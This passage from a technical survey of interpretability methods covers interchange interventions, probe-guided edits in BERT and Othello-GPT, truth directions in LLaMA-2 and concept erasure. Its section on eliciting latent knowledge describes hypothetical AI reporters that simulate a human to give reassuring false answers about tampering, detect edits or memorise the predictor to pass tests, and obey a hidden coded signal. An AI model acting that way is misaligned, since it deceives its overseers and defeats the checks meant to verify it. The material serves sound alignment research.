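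At the first layer, DAS found subspaces with an IIA of 100%, where chance is about 50%. A brute-force search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned subspaces reached 73%. An alternative algorithm that stores the identity of the first object never scored above 55%. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the training pairs, so the 100% is somewhat inflated. A search this flexible can also find subspaces that the network does not normally use.

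### Rival algorithms in a larger model

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* so that it also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. They applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which had to say "yes" if a price lay between two bounds and "no" otherwise. One candidate algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and then whether it is below the upper one. Another finds the midpoint of the range and checks whether the price is close enough to it. Both give the right answer on every input, so ordinary test questions cannot distinguish them.

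Swaps can distinguish whether Alpaca stores "above the lower bound" or the midpoint of the range. Suppose the base question is whether $1.00 is between $2.00 and $6.00, and the source question is whether $5.00 is between $4.00 and $9.00. If Alpaca stores "above the lower bound", copying this value from the source should change its answer to "yes", because $1.00 is also below $6.00. If it stores the midpoint, copying the source's $6.50 should leave the answer at "no", because $1.00 is still too far from that midpoint.

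Alpaca answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, and no algorithm's IIA could be expected to go much higher than that. The two algorithms that Wu and colleagues built from boundary checks reached or slightly exceeded 85%. The midpoint algorithm and one that stores the whole range peaked at about 72%. With a random rotation, the boundary algorithms scored about 50% and the other two about 60%, so the 72% peak is only about 12 points above the random result.

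DAS remains a standard method. Its main drawback is that researchers have to train a separate rotation for every site they want to try. Chang and colleagues propose narrowing down the sites first, which made DAS about 20 times faster on one task.

### A relation, or the two words it relates

A perfect IIA does not establish whether *L* contains a computed variable or raw-input information, a distinction that matters a great deal for readouts. In the three-number example, suppose that *L* holds *x* and *y* separately and that later layers add them. Copying *L* from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) will bring across both 4 and 5, and the network will output 12, just as it would if *L* held their sum.

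Geiger and colleagues tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". They hypothesized that BERT works out whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, then reverses the result if the sentences are negated. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found a subspace for the entailment relation at layer 9, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

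They then trained a second rotation within that subspace to test whether part of it held only the identity of the first word. It did, with an IIA of up to 98%. They concluded that the subspace was a "data structure" holding the two words. BERT had apparently not yet computed the relation between them.

The network that compared pairs of objects passed the same test. When Geiger and colleagues looked for the identity of the first object inside the subspace for "the first two objects match", the IIA was about 50%, no better than chance. The network had computed whether the objects matched and stored the result in a form from which the objects' identities could not be separated.

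### Scoring the readout on the same swap

Geiger and colleagues scored only the network's output, but an experimenter can score a readout in the same way. Suppose a readout *g* has learned to report *x* + *y* from a layer's whole activation, and *L* is one part of that activation. After copying *L* from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3), the experimenter records both the network's output and the readout's answer. If *g* gets the sum from *L*, it answers 9. If it adds copies of *x* and *y* stored elsewhere in the layer, it still answers 3. Its score is

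(1/*n*) Σ 1[*g*(*h<sub>b</sub>* | do(*L* = *L*(*s*))) = *S*(*s*)],

where *h<sub>b</sub>* is the layer's activation on the base and the *n* pairs are ones in which *S* differs between base and source.

The swap must leave some of the activation unchanged. If the experimenter copies the entire activation, *g* receives what it would receive on the source input, so it must give the source's answer no matter how it computes that answer.

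If *L* holds *x* and *y* separately, a readout that adds them will answer 9, the same answer it would give by reading a stored sum. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter can look for a part of *L* that holds only *x* and copy just that part. A readout that does the addition will then answer 4 + 2 = 6. If no such part exists, as in the network that compared objects, it is much more likely that the network worked out the answer itself.

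### Editing an activation through the probe

Interchange interventions need a source input with the right value. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, instead used a probe to calculate the new activation. They applied this to sentences with two possible grammatical structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling." The missing word is "were" if she saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if she saw the boy while the dog was falling.

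They first trained a probe to predict a sentence's structure from one layer of BERT. One type of probe predicted how many steps apart two words are in the sentence's grammatical tree, and another predicted how deep each word is in the tree. They then ran BERT on an ambiguous sentence, chose one of the two structures and measured the error between that structure and the probe's prediction. Keeping the probe fixed, they repeatedly nudged the activation in whichever direction reduced this error:

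*z*′ ← *z*′ − α ∇*L*(*g*(*z*′), *t*),

where *z*′ is the activation, *g* the probe, *t* the chosen structure, *L* the error and α the step size. They stopped when 5,000 updates in a row had brought no improvement, and passed the result, which they called a counterfactual embedding, to BERT's remaining layers.

The edit is designed to change the probe's answer, so all the evidence comes from the network's behavior. If the network's answer also changes in the expected way, the probe and the network use at least some of the same information. If it doesn't, the probe may be computing the structure from information the network doesn't use, as the recomputing readout does in the XOR network.

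Edits made with a nonlinear distance probe made plural verbs more likely when they pushed BERT towards the structure that requires "were" than when they pushed it towards the other structure. This held for edits at any layer from 4 to 21 of the 24-layer model. Edits made with depth probes had no consistent effect, although those probes also predicted depth well.

Tucker and colleagues then tried a version of BERT trained to answer questions. Probes of this model were accurate too, but the edits had no consistent effect on its answers. The researchers suggested that the model might not use grammatical structure, but said they could not prove it.

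### When a property has two copies

A year later, the same three researchers and two colleagues found a better explanation in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022). They pointed out that a network may store a property more than once. Suppose an activation holds the same value twice, as (1, 1). The network uses the first copy, but the probe has learned to use the second, with weights (0, 1). Using the probe to edit the value to −1 changes the activation to (1, −1). This flips the probe's answer but not the network's, so the network wrongly appears not to use the property.

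Amnesic probing is less vulnerable to this problem because it tends to remove every linear copy of the information. An edit made through one probe damages the activation far less, but it changes only what that probe reads.

To check whether BERT stores grammatical information redundantly, Tucker and colleagues split its 768-number activations in half and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the grammatical tree. For the original BERT, the first half contained 2.2 nats (a unit of information, like bits), the second half 2.6, and both together 2.7. If the halves had contained different information, the total would have been close to 4.8.

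They solved this by hiding a random selection of the activation's numbers from the probe at each training step. A probe trained this way cannot rely on one copy, because that copy will often be missing. In the two-number example, it would learn weights such as (0.5, 0.5), and using it to edit the activation would give (−1, −1), which changes the network's answer as well.

Edits made through these dropout probes had a larger effect on the question-answering model. For sentences like "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?", edits at layer 2 made through an ordinary probe shifted the model's probabilities by at most 2 percentage points. When the probe was trained with half of its input numbers hidden, the shift was about 20 points. The model was using grammatical structure, which edits through the earlier probes had failed to show. Editing the model's representations towards the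 correct structure also improved its answers to other questions that depended on grammar.

Hiding numbers made the probes slightly less accurate at predicting grammatical structure, so the probe that best predicts a property is not always the one whose edits best show whether the model uses it. Some results were still negative. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no probe's edits shifted the probabilities by more than 1 point. But these models answered "follows" to every test sentence, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect.

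### Board positions in Othello

The clearest demonstrations of probe-guided editing use the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then changes colour, so working out which moves are legal requires knowing what is on the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games written as lists of moves. The training data did not include the rules or a description of the board, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

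The researchers trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. Nonlinear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. This suggests that the probes weren't just computing the board from the list of moves, although the moves may be harder to extract from an untrained network.

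They then used the nonlinear probe to edit the board. To turn a white disc black, for example, they adjusted the activation by gradient descent until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers also use activations that still reflect the original game. In one example, a probe on the layer after the first edit already classified the disc as its original colour again.

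Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, so each edit can be checked against a specific new set of moves. The researchers took the model's top *N* moves, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors per board. Without the edits, its moves would have averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

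Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game can reach, so the model could not have memorized the right answers for them. The average was 0.06 errors with these edits, against 2.59 without them.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model stores the board in a simpler, linear form. They trained linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%, slightly above the nonlinear probe's 98.7%.

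A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, since "mine" means black when black is about to move and white when white is. Colour is therefore an XOR of the two, which a linear probe could not compute from what the model stored. The nonlinear probe was probably doing a little inference of its own, converting "mine" into "black" by working out whose turn it was. Edits made with it still succeeded because, on any given turn, changing a disc's colour also changes its owner. A successful edit thus shows that the probe's answer is related to something the network uses, but does not show that the network stores the answer in the form the probe reports.

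With the simpler representation, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding one vector at each layer, with no gradient descent:

| Edit | No edit | Through the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.723 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

They also found signs that the model doesn't rely only on its representation of the board to find legal moves. In the second half of a game, it often settled on the right moves before the layer where a probe could first read the whole board correctly. Perhaps it uses shortcuts when few squares are empty. But editing the board representation still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model was evidently using that representation as well.

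In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

### Truth directions of similar accuracy

Probes may predict a property equally well even though their directions differ in how much they affect the network. Marks and Tegmark showed this in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones in the language model LLaMA-2.

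They began with an interchange intervention to find out where to edit. They gave the model a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked it for the next label. They then copied in activations from a run with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago", one layer and position at a time. Apart from those at the city's name and the very end of the prompt, the activations that mattered most were at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation.

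At that site, they trained probes on statements about cities. One method was logistic regression, which looks for the direction that best separates true from false statements. Another, which they called mass-mean probing, subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones. They scaled each direction so that adding it to the average activation for false statements would produce the same output from its own probe as the average activation for true ones.

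They tested the directions on statements about a different subject, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." Let *D* be the model's probability of answering TRUE minus its probability of answering FALSE. The size of the effect on false statements is

(*D*<sub>false, edited</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>) / (*D*<sub>true</sub> − *D*<sub>false</sub>).

A value of 0 means the edit had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident in false statements as it normally is in true ones. For true statements, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction and measured the opposite change.

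| Probe trained on | Method | 13B model, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B model, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
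| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The truth probes were about equally accurate on the Spanish statements. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean direction from the city statements had about five times the effect of the logistic regression direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the effects of the two methods were much closer.

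A small example shows how equally accurate probes can differ in this way. Suppose a network stores truth as *t* = ±1 along the direction (1, 0) and an unrelated feature as *f* = ±0.5 along (1, 1). When *f* = 0.5, a true statement has activation (1.5, 0.5) and a false one has (−0.5, 0.5). The average true activation minus the average false one is (2, 0), and adding this difference to the false activation gives exactly the true one.

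Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1) because it cancels out the unrelated feature and separates the statements by the widest margin. Both directions classify all four activations correctly. But adding (1, −1) to (−0.5, 0.5) gives (0.5, −0.5), which changes the unrelated feature along with truth. If later layers read only the first number, this edit also has half the effect. The best direction for reading a property is not necessarily the best one for changing it, so a weak effect may reflect the choice of probe rather than what the network uses.

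A language model may keep track of truth because separating true statements from false ones helps it predict the text that follows. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed with a one-layer model that this helps if true statements tend to appear near other true statements.

The last two rows of the table show that an edit can strongly change a model's answers even when its direction comes from a probe that detects truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark trained these probes to tell likely text from unlikely text, with no labels for truth. As truth probes they did poorly, and on some sets of statements they were worse than chance. Yet in the smaller model, the mass-mean direction for likely text changed the answers far more than the logistic regression direction for truth did. This may be because likelihood and truth have a correlation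 of 0.95 for these Spanish statements. For negated statements, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'goat'", the correlation is −0.89, so repeating the edits on them would help to show whether a direction changes the model's judgement of truth or only of how likely a sentence is.

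## Eliciting latent knowledge and the readout that simulates a human, 2021 to 2022

In the Spanish statements, truth and likelihood were so closely correlated that a direction for one could be mistaken for a direction for the other. A similar confusion is more serious when people want to use a readout to learn things they cannot check. The true answer and the answer a person would believe may then match on every training example and differ only in the cases where people need the readout.

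In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make very capable AI systems safe. They imagined an AI system that operates the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. Its main part is a predictor, a network that takes some camera footage and a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system considers many plans and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

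However, the video can look good even if the diamond is gone, because someone might swap it for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly in the second case, the predictor presumably has to represent that the camera will be filming a picture, so its activations should contain this information even though the video doesn't show it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a readout, the reporter, to reveal such information when asked questions like "Is the diamond in the room?"

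### Two reporters with the same training loss

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases where people are sure of the answer. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and easily see any tampering. The hope is that the reporter will still answer correctly when people can no longer follow what is happening.

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the person each use a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's variables might record what is at each point in space, while the person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond's location in the predictor's variables and gives the matching description.

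Another possible reporter is the human simulator. It takes only the original footage, the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then infers what a person who saw them would believe. This is reader-side inference, but the consequences are worse than in the XOR network because the human simulator reproduces a person's mistakes, while the recomputing readout gets the XOR right. If the fake diamond would fool a person, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

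Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it copies their errors.

More informative training data can expose some reporters that simulate a human, but not all of them. Suppose a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the result. The operator might exploit software vulnerability number 9 of a hundred, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong. A reporter that simulates someone who checks all hundred will get it right, but will still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

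Friedl, Ward and colleagues later proved a general version of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). If an evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, a training method that does not favour any of the systems that do equally well in training may produce one that gives the answers the evaluator would believe. The theorem does not establish how likely this is. It also does not rule out methods that favour one system over another because of how it works inside, which is what Christiano and colleagues tried next.

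### Penalising the use of late variables

Christiano and colleagues considered adding to the reporter's training loss a penalty that depends on how the reporter computes its answers. If two reporters answer the training questions equally well, training should favour the one with the lower penalty.

Penalising complexity may not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a kind of dictionary, but that dictionary may have to be very large if the predictor is large. Penalising computation time has a similar weakness, since looking up an answer in a huge predictor can take longer than simulating a person.

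Another proposal was to penalise the reporter for depending on variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the predicted video, which is computed last, whereas the direct translator needs only the variables that lead up to it, such as the diamond's position. The reporter would select which activations to read, and its penalty would be the time the predictor takes to compute them plus the time the reporter takes to use them. Without the penalty for its own time, the reporter could read the predictor's inputs and redo the whole calculation.

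Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves behind a fake screen that may later rip in view of the camera. The direct translator can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe.

The counterexample is a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and then goes through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, it is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet clear whether it will be safe.

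Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay in the room or that people will believe it has stayed. With the careful robber, this reporter can answer once it detects the tampering, while the direct translator needs more of the predictor's calculation. Training may favour this shortcut if it ever saves time on the training examples, where people's beliefs are correct.

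This also limits what an ablation can show. Deleting the predicted video would not change the shortcut reporter's answer about the careful robber, because the reporter stops before reading the video. It would not change the direct translator's answer either. An answer that survives the deletion of a network's output may therefore come from an earlier variable, but not necessarily the one the readout is supposed to report.

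### Changing the predictor but not the video

Another penalty is closer to an intervention, because it depends on what the reporter would do if the predictor worked differently inside. The direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, and its answers would become gibberish if those variables came to represent something else. The human simulator needs only the variables that represent the footage, the actions and the predicted video, so its answers would still make sense if everything else changed.

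For example, suppose we change the XOR network to store 1 − *s* instead of *s*, and change its last layer to convert this back, so that its outputs stay the same. The recomputing readout is still right on all four inputs, but the lookup readout is now wrong on all four, which is a good sign in this test.

Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. A reporter "works" with a predictor if its answers seem plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. Since nobody could count all such predictors, they proposed measuring how easy it is to find a simple one. For a predictor with parameters θ, let

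*L*(θ) = *C*(θ) + ‖θ‖²,

where *C*(θ) measures how implausible the reporter's answers are with that predictor and ‖θ‖² is a rough measure of the predictor's complexity. Starting from the real predictor, θ₀, gradient descent searches for an alternative, θ′, with the lowest possible *L*. The penalty is then

*L*(θ₀) − *L*(θ′) + ‖φ‖²,

where φ stands for the reporter's own parameters. The human simulator should work with much simpler predictors than the real one, which makes *L*(θ′) small and the penalty large. The direct translator works only with predictors that keep much of the real one's structure, so *L*(θ′) should stay closer to *L*(θ₀).

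The counterexample is a reporter that has memorised what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it checks a randomly chosen part of the predictor, which takes very little time. If that part matches, it answers like the human simulator, and otherwise it answers with nonsense. This reporter works with only one predictor, so it does as well as possible on this measure.

Memorising the predictor requires extra parameters, which might make training favour the direct translator. But an enormous predictor can have a short description if, for example, it simulates a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. It would also need information about how those atoms are initially arranged, including the ones that make up people, which is not simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work but did not consider the question settled.

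### A readout that detects the edit

The memorising reporter exposes a weakness in any test that edits activations. A readout that can detect an edit may use one method during the test and another the rest of the time.

We can build such a readout for the XOR network. Suppose the network stores everything twice, as (*a*, *b*, *s*, *a*, *b*, *s*), and the experimenter edits only the first copy. The detecting readout compares the two copies. If they match, it calculates *a* XOR *b*; otherwise it outputs the third number, as the lookup readout does.

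| Situation, for the input (1,0) | Activation | Lookup readout | Recomputing readout | Detecting readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (1,0,1,1,0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Experimenter changes the first *s* | (1,0,0,1,0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Experimenter changes the first *b* | (1,1,1,1,0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The network itself stores the wrong *s* | (1,0,0,1,0,0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The detecting readout passes both tests that distinguished the lookup readout from the recomputing one. But when the network makes a mistake of its own, the two copies match, and the readout computes the correct XOR instead of reporting the value the network stored.

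Changing both copies of *s* would reveal the problem, because it produces the same activation as the network's own mistake. Ideally, then, an edited activation should be indistinguishable from those for which people will rely on the readout. This is hard in practice, partly because edits can create activations that no input produces.

### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited others to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, of which 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, but several entries and counterexamples are directly relevant to causal tests.

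Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are sensitive to the predictor's internal state. If the predicted video is the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief has hacked the camera, the human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator will give different ones. But a reporter could also use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers would then vary with the activations, but we couldn't use them to find out where the diamond is.

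Interchange interventions are harder to pass this way because the readout must give the specific answer that the copied value implies. But the experimenter must know the right answer for the source run to score them, and nobody knows it in the hardest ELK cases.

Two entries tried to improve the penalty for working with many predictors by extending it to any reporter that could easily be converted into one that does. The memorising reporter is an example, since removing its check would convert it. The Alignment Research Center replied that the reporter's workings could be so scrambled that removing the check would be as hard as training a new human simulator from scratch.

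Abram Demski's prize-winning entry used the reporter to define interventions. The procedure starts with an ordinary case and a question, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and selects a different answer. It then finds the smallest change to the predictor's activations that makes the reporter give that answer, and reruns the later parts of the predictor with that change. The reporter answers other questions about the altered situation, and a person judges whether those answers are plausible. The edits resemble those Tucker and colleagues made through probes, but here the results would also be used to train the reporter.

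The Alignment Research Center gave a counterexample in which the reporter monitors one small part of the predictor, called the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person watching the video. If the signal changes, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates a person answering questions under that assumption. Changing the signal takes a smaller edit than realistically changing the diamond's position, so the search for the smallest edit will result in a change to the signal. The reporter's answers will then be consistent with one another even though the edit did not alter the predictor's information about the diamond.

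Checking the predictor's output as well might expose the simplest version of this trick. If the diamond's absence would be visible on camera, an edit that really removes the diamond should also remove it from the predicted video, while an edit to an otherwise unimportant signal should not. This check would not help when the camera shows a fake, because the video would look the same whether or not the diamond was there.

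### Worst cases and existing systems

Christiano and colleagues reported no experiments, so these counterexamples are not evidence that any existing readout behaves this way. They wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, because a method that works on current systems might fail with little warning soon after AI surpasses human abilities. They therefore rejected a proposal as soon as they found a coherent scenario in which it failed, even an unlikely one. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that some of the exotic examples it looks for may interest only theorists, and that finding one would not settle how to measure possible failures.

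The memorising reporter is a problem when the causal test is part of training, because training then rewards it for passing. Researchers usually train a probe only to predict a property and edit the activations afterwards, so its training doesn't reward detecting edits. The probe may still respond strangely to edited activations, but not because it has learned to pass the test. The counterexample would become more relevant if developers started selecting readouts by their scores on causal tests.

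Christiano and colleagues still recommended using imperfect penalties in practice. They proposed training many reporters with different penalties and data, then treating a plan as unsafe if even one reported tampering. A human simulator tends to err by giving the reassuring answer that a person would believe, so a single warning is worth taking seriously even if most reporters disagree. They thought this approach might well work when the main difficulty is translating between the predictor's concepts and ours, but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that carry out their own optimisation.

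The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests examining the reasons behind the predictor's output instead of relying on a reporter's answers. The approach would use cases without tampering to find the normal explanation for why the predicted video shows the diamond in the vault, then check whether that explanation holds for a new case. If the video shows the diamond for some other reason, that is a warning sign even if nobody can identify the reason. ARC called this only a "vague hope", since the approach would first need a way to find such explanations inside a network.

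## What removing a property leaves behind, 2022 to 2025

Tests that delete a property can mislead with ordinary probes as well as with the hypothetical reporters in the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples. An unused property will look important if the deletion also destroys other information that the network needs, and a property the network uses may look unimportant if the deletion leaves it behind in another form.

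### Removing more than the property

Iterative nullspace projection, the deletion method used in the original amnesic probing experiments, removes whatever directions a probe uses. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may also use other features, even when the property's own features would give it perfect accuracy.

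Suppose an activation has two numbers, a task feature *m* and a property *p*, and the probe's training data contain only (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The probe could predict *p* from the second number alone, but training tends to favour the classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from both classes. A boundary based on *p* alone is 1 away from each point, while one that weights both numbers equally is √2 (about 1.41) away. The probe therefore learns the weights (1, 1), and removing the component of each activation along that direction turns both points into (0, 0). A network that answers from *m* alone then falls to chance, although it never used *p*. Kumar and colleagues' proof requires the two features to be correlated only for the points closest to the boundary.

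To test this on real text, the researchers trained classifiers on examples in which a chosen property never varied, so that the classifiers would not use it. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words like "nobody" and "never", which often accompany contradictions. Removing this property should not have affected the frozen classifier, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the projection. On two sets of tweets, where the properties were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

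Amnesic probing would have indicated that all these classifiers used the properties. Comparing the result with that of removing random directions may not prevent this mistake, because a few random directions are unlikely to overlap much with the task feature.

Stopping the projection early can also make a classifier depend more on the property being removed. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the irrelevant property was sentence length. When the two labels agreed on 80% of examples, the projection mixed the two features together. By the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 points, more than before the projection.

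### What linear erasure guarantees

Removal can also take out too little. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, defined what it means for a removal to succeed against a particular family of classifiers. Activations *X* are guarded against a property *Z* if

H<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) − H<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*) < ε.

Here H<sub>V</sub>(*Z*) is the average log loss from always predicting the label frequencies, which is the lowest a classifier can reach without reading the activations. H<sub>V</sub>(*Z* | *X*) is the lowest average log loss that a classifier in the family *V* can reach by reading them. If *V* contains the linear classifiers, this condition is linear guardedness.

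In the XOR network, deleting *s* leaves (*a*, *b*). The pairs whose XOR is 0, (0, 0) and (1, 1), average (½, ½), and so do the pairs whose XOR is 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neither bit is correlated with the answer, so a logistic probe can do no better than predict a probability of one half for every input. The pair is perfectly guarded, but it still determines the XOR, which equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab* on every input.

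Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers log loss rather than accuracy, so a probe can still get three of the four XOR cases right. Linear guardedness can also fail within a subset of the data. Among inputs with *a* = 0, for instance, the XOR equals *b*. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore distinguishes guardedness over all the data from a condition that must hold within each class of a task. It also notes that an eraser fitted on one sample does not necessarily guard new data.

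A guarded property can reappear in the output of a linear layer. Ravfogel and colleagues considered four clusters arranged like the XOR inputs, where a classifier with four labels can identify the cluster and therefore the property. They then erased gender from BERT's activations for short biographies and trained classifiers specifically to reveal it. Classifiers with only four to eight labels recovered almost all the information about gender. BERT's word-prediction layer chooses among thousands of words, so erasing a property from the last layer does not guarantee that the predicted words are independent of it.

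### LEACE: the smallest linear erasure

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest edit that achieves linear guardedness. They first proved that activations linearly guard a property exactly when every class has the same average activation. Equivalently, every number in the activation has zero covariance with every class label.

The proof that equal class averages are enough to prevent linear prediction of the class uses Jensen's inequality. For any convex loss, such as log loss, a linear predictor's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class's average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can beat one that always gives the same answer.

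Now consider edits of the form *r*(*x*) = *Px* + *b*, where *P* is a matrix. Such an edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if *P*Σ<sub>XZ</sub> = 0, where Σ<sub>XZ</sub> contains the covariances between activations and labels. Many matrices satisfy this, including the zero matrix, which deletes everything. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, uses the one that changes the activations least:

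*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*QW*(*x* − μ).

It works in five steps:

1. Subtract the average activation, μ.
2. Multiply by *W*, which "whitens" the activations so that they vary equally in every direction.
3. Apply *Q*, which keeps only the part in the subspace spanned by the columns of *W*Σ<sub>XZ</sub>, where the activations covary with the property.
4. Undo the whitening with *W*⁺.
5. Subtract the result from the original activation.

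The formula needs only averages and covariances, so there is no probe to train. The edit minimises the average squared distance between *r*(*x*) and *x*, and the same edit remains the best if some directions count more than others in measuring distance. (Formally, it is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product.)

In the earlier two-number example, truth is *t* = ±1 along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature is *f* = ±0.5 along (1, 1). LEACE subtracts exactly *t* × (1, 0). Mean projection, a method from 2022, deletes everything along the difference between the class averages, which here means deleting the whole first number. Nullspace projection starts by removing the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, (1, −1).

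| Statement | Activation | LEACE | Mean projection | Nullspace projection, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, *f* = 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| True, *f* = −0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| False, *f* = 0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| False, *f* = −0.5 | (−1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |

LEACE and mean projection both make true and false statements identical, but mean projection also removes *f* from the first number. One round of nullspace projection leaves truth partly readable, and a second round leaves only zeros. The average squared change is 1 for LEACE, 1.25 for mean projection and 1.5 after two rounds of nullspace projection.

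However, LEACE does not solve the problem of correlated features. Given only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the example with *m* and *p*, it also turns both into (0, 0), because *m* covaries with *p*.

### Amnesic probing with smaller edits

When Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT, nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions trying to erase part of speech, and a classifier could still predict it better than by guessing the most common tag, while LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. The method also changed where part of speech seemed to matter. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6, but LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11.

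Dobrzeniecka and colleagues tested all three methods with the original controls, which compare each removal with the removal of random directions and then restore the correct labels. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal.

| Property | Method | Directions removed | BERT after removal | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | Nullspace | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
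| Dependency label | Mean | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
| Dependency label | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Fine part of speech | Nullspace | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 92.2% |
| Fine part of speech | Mean | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% | 96.8% |
| Fine part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% | 96.8% |
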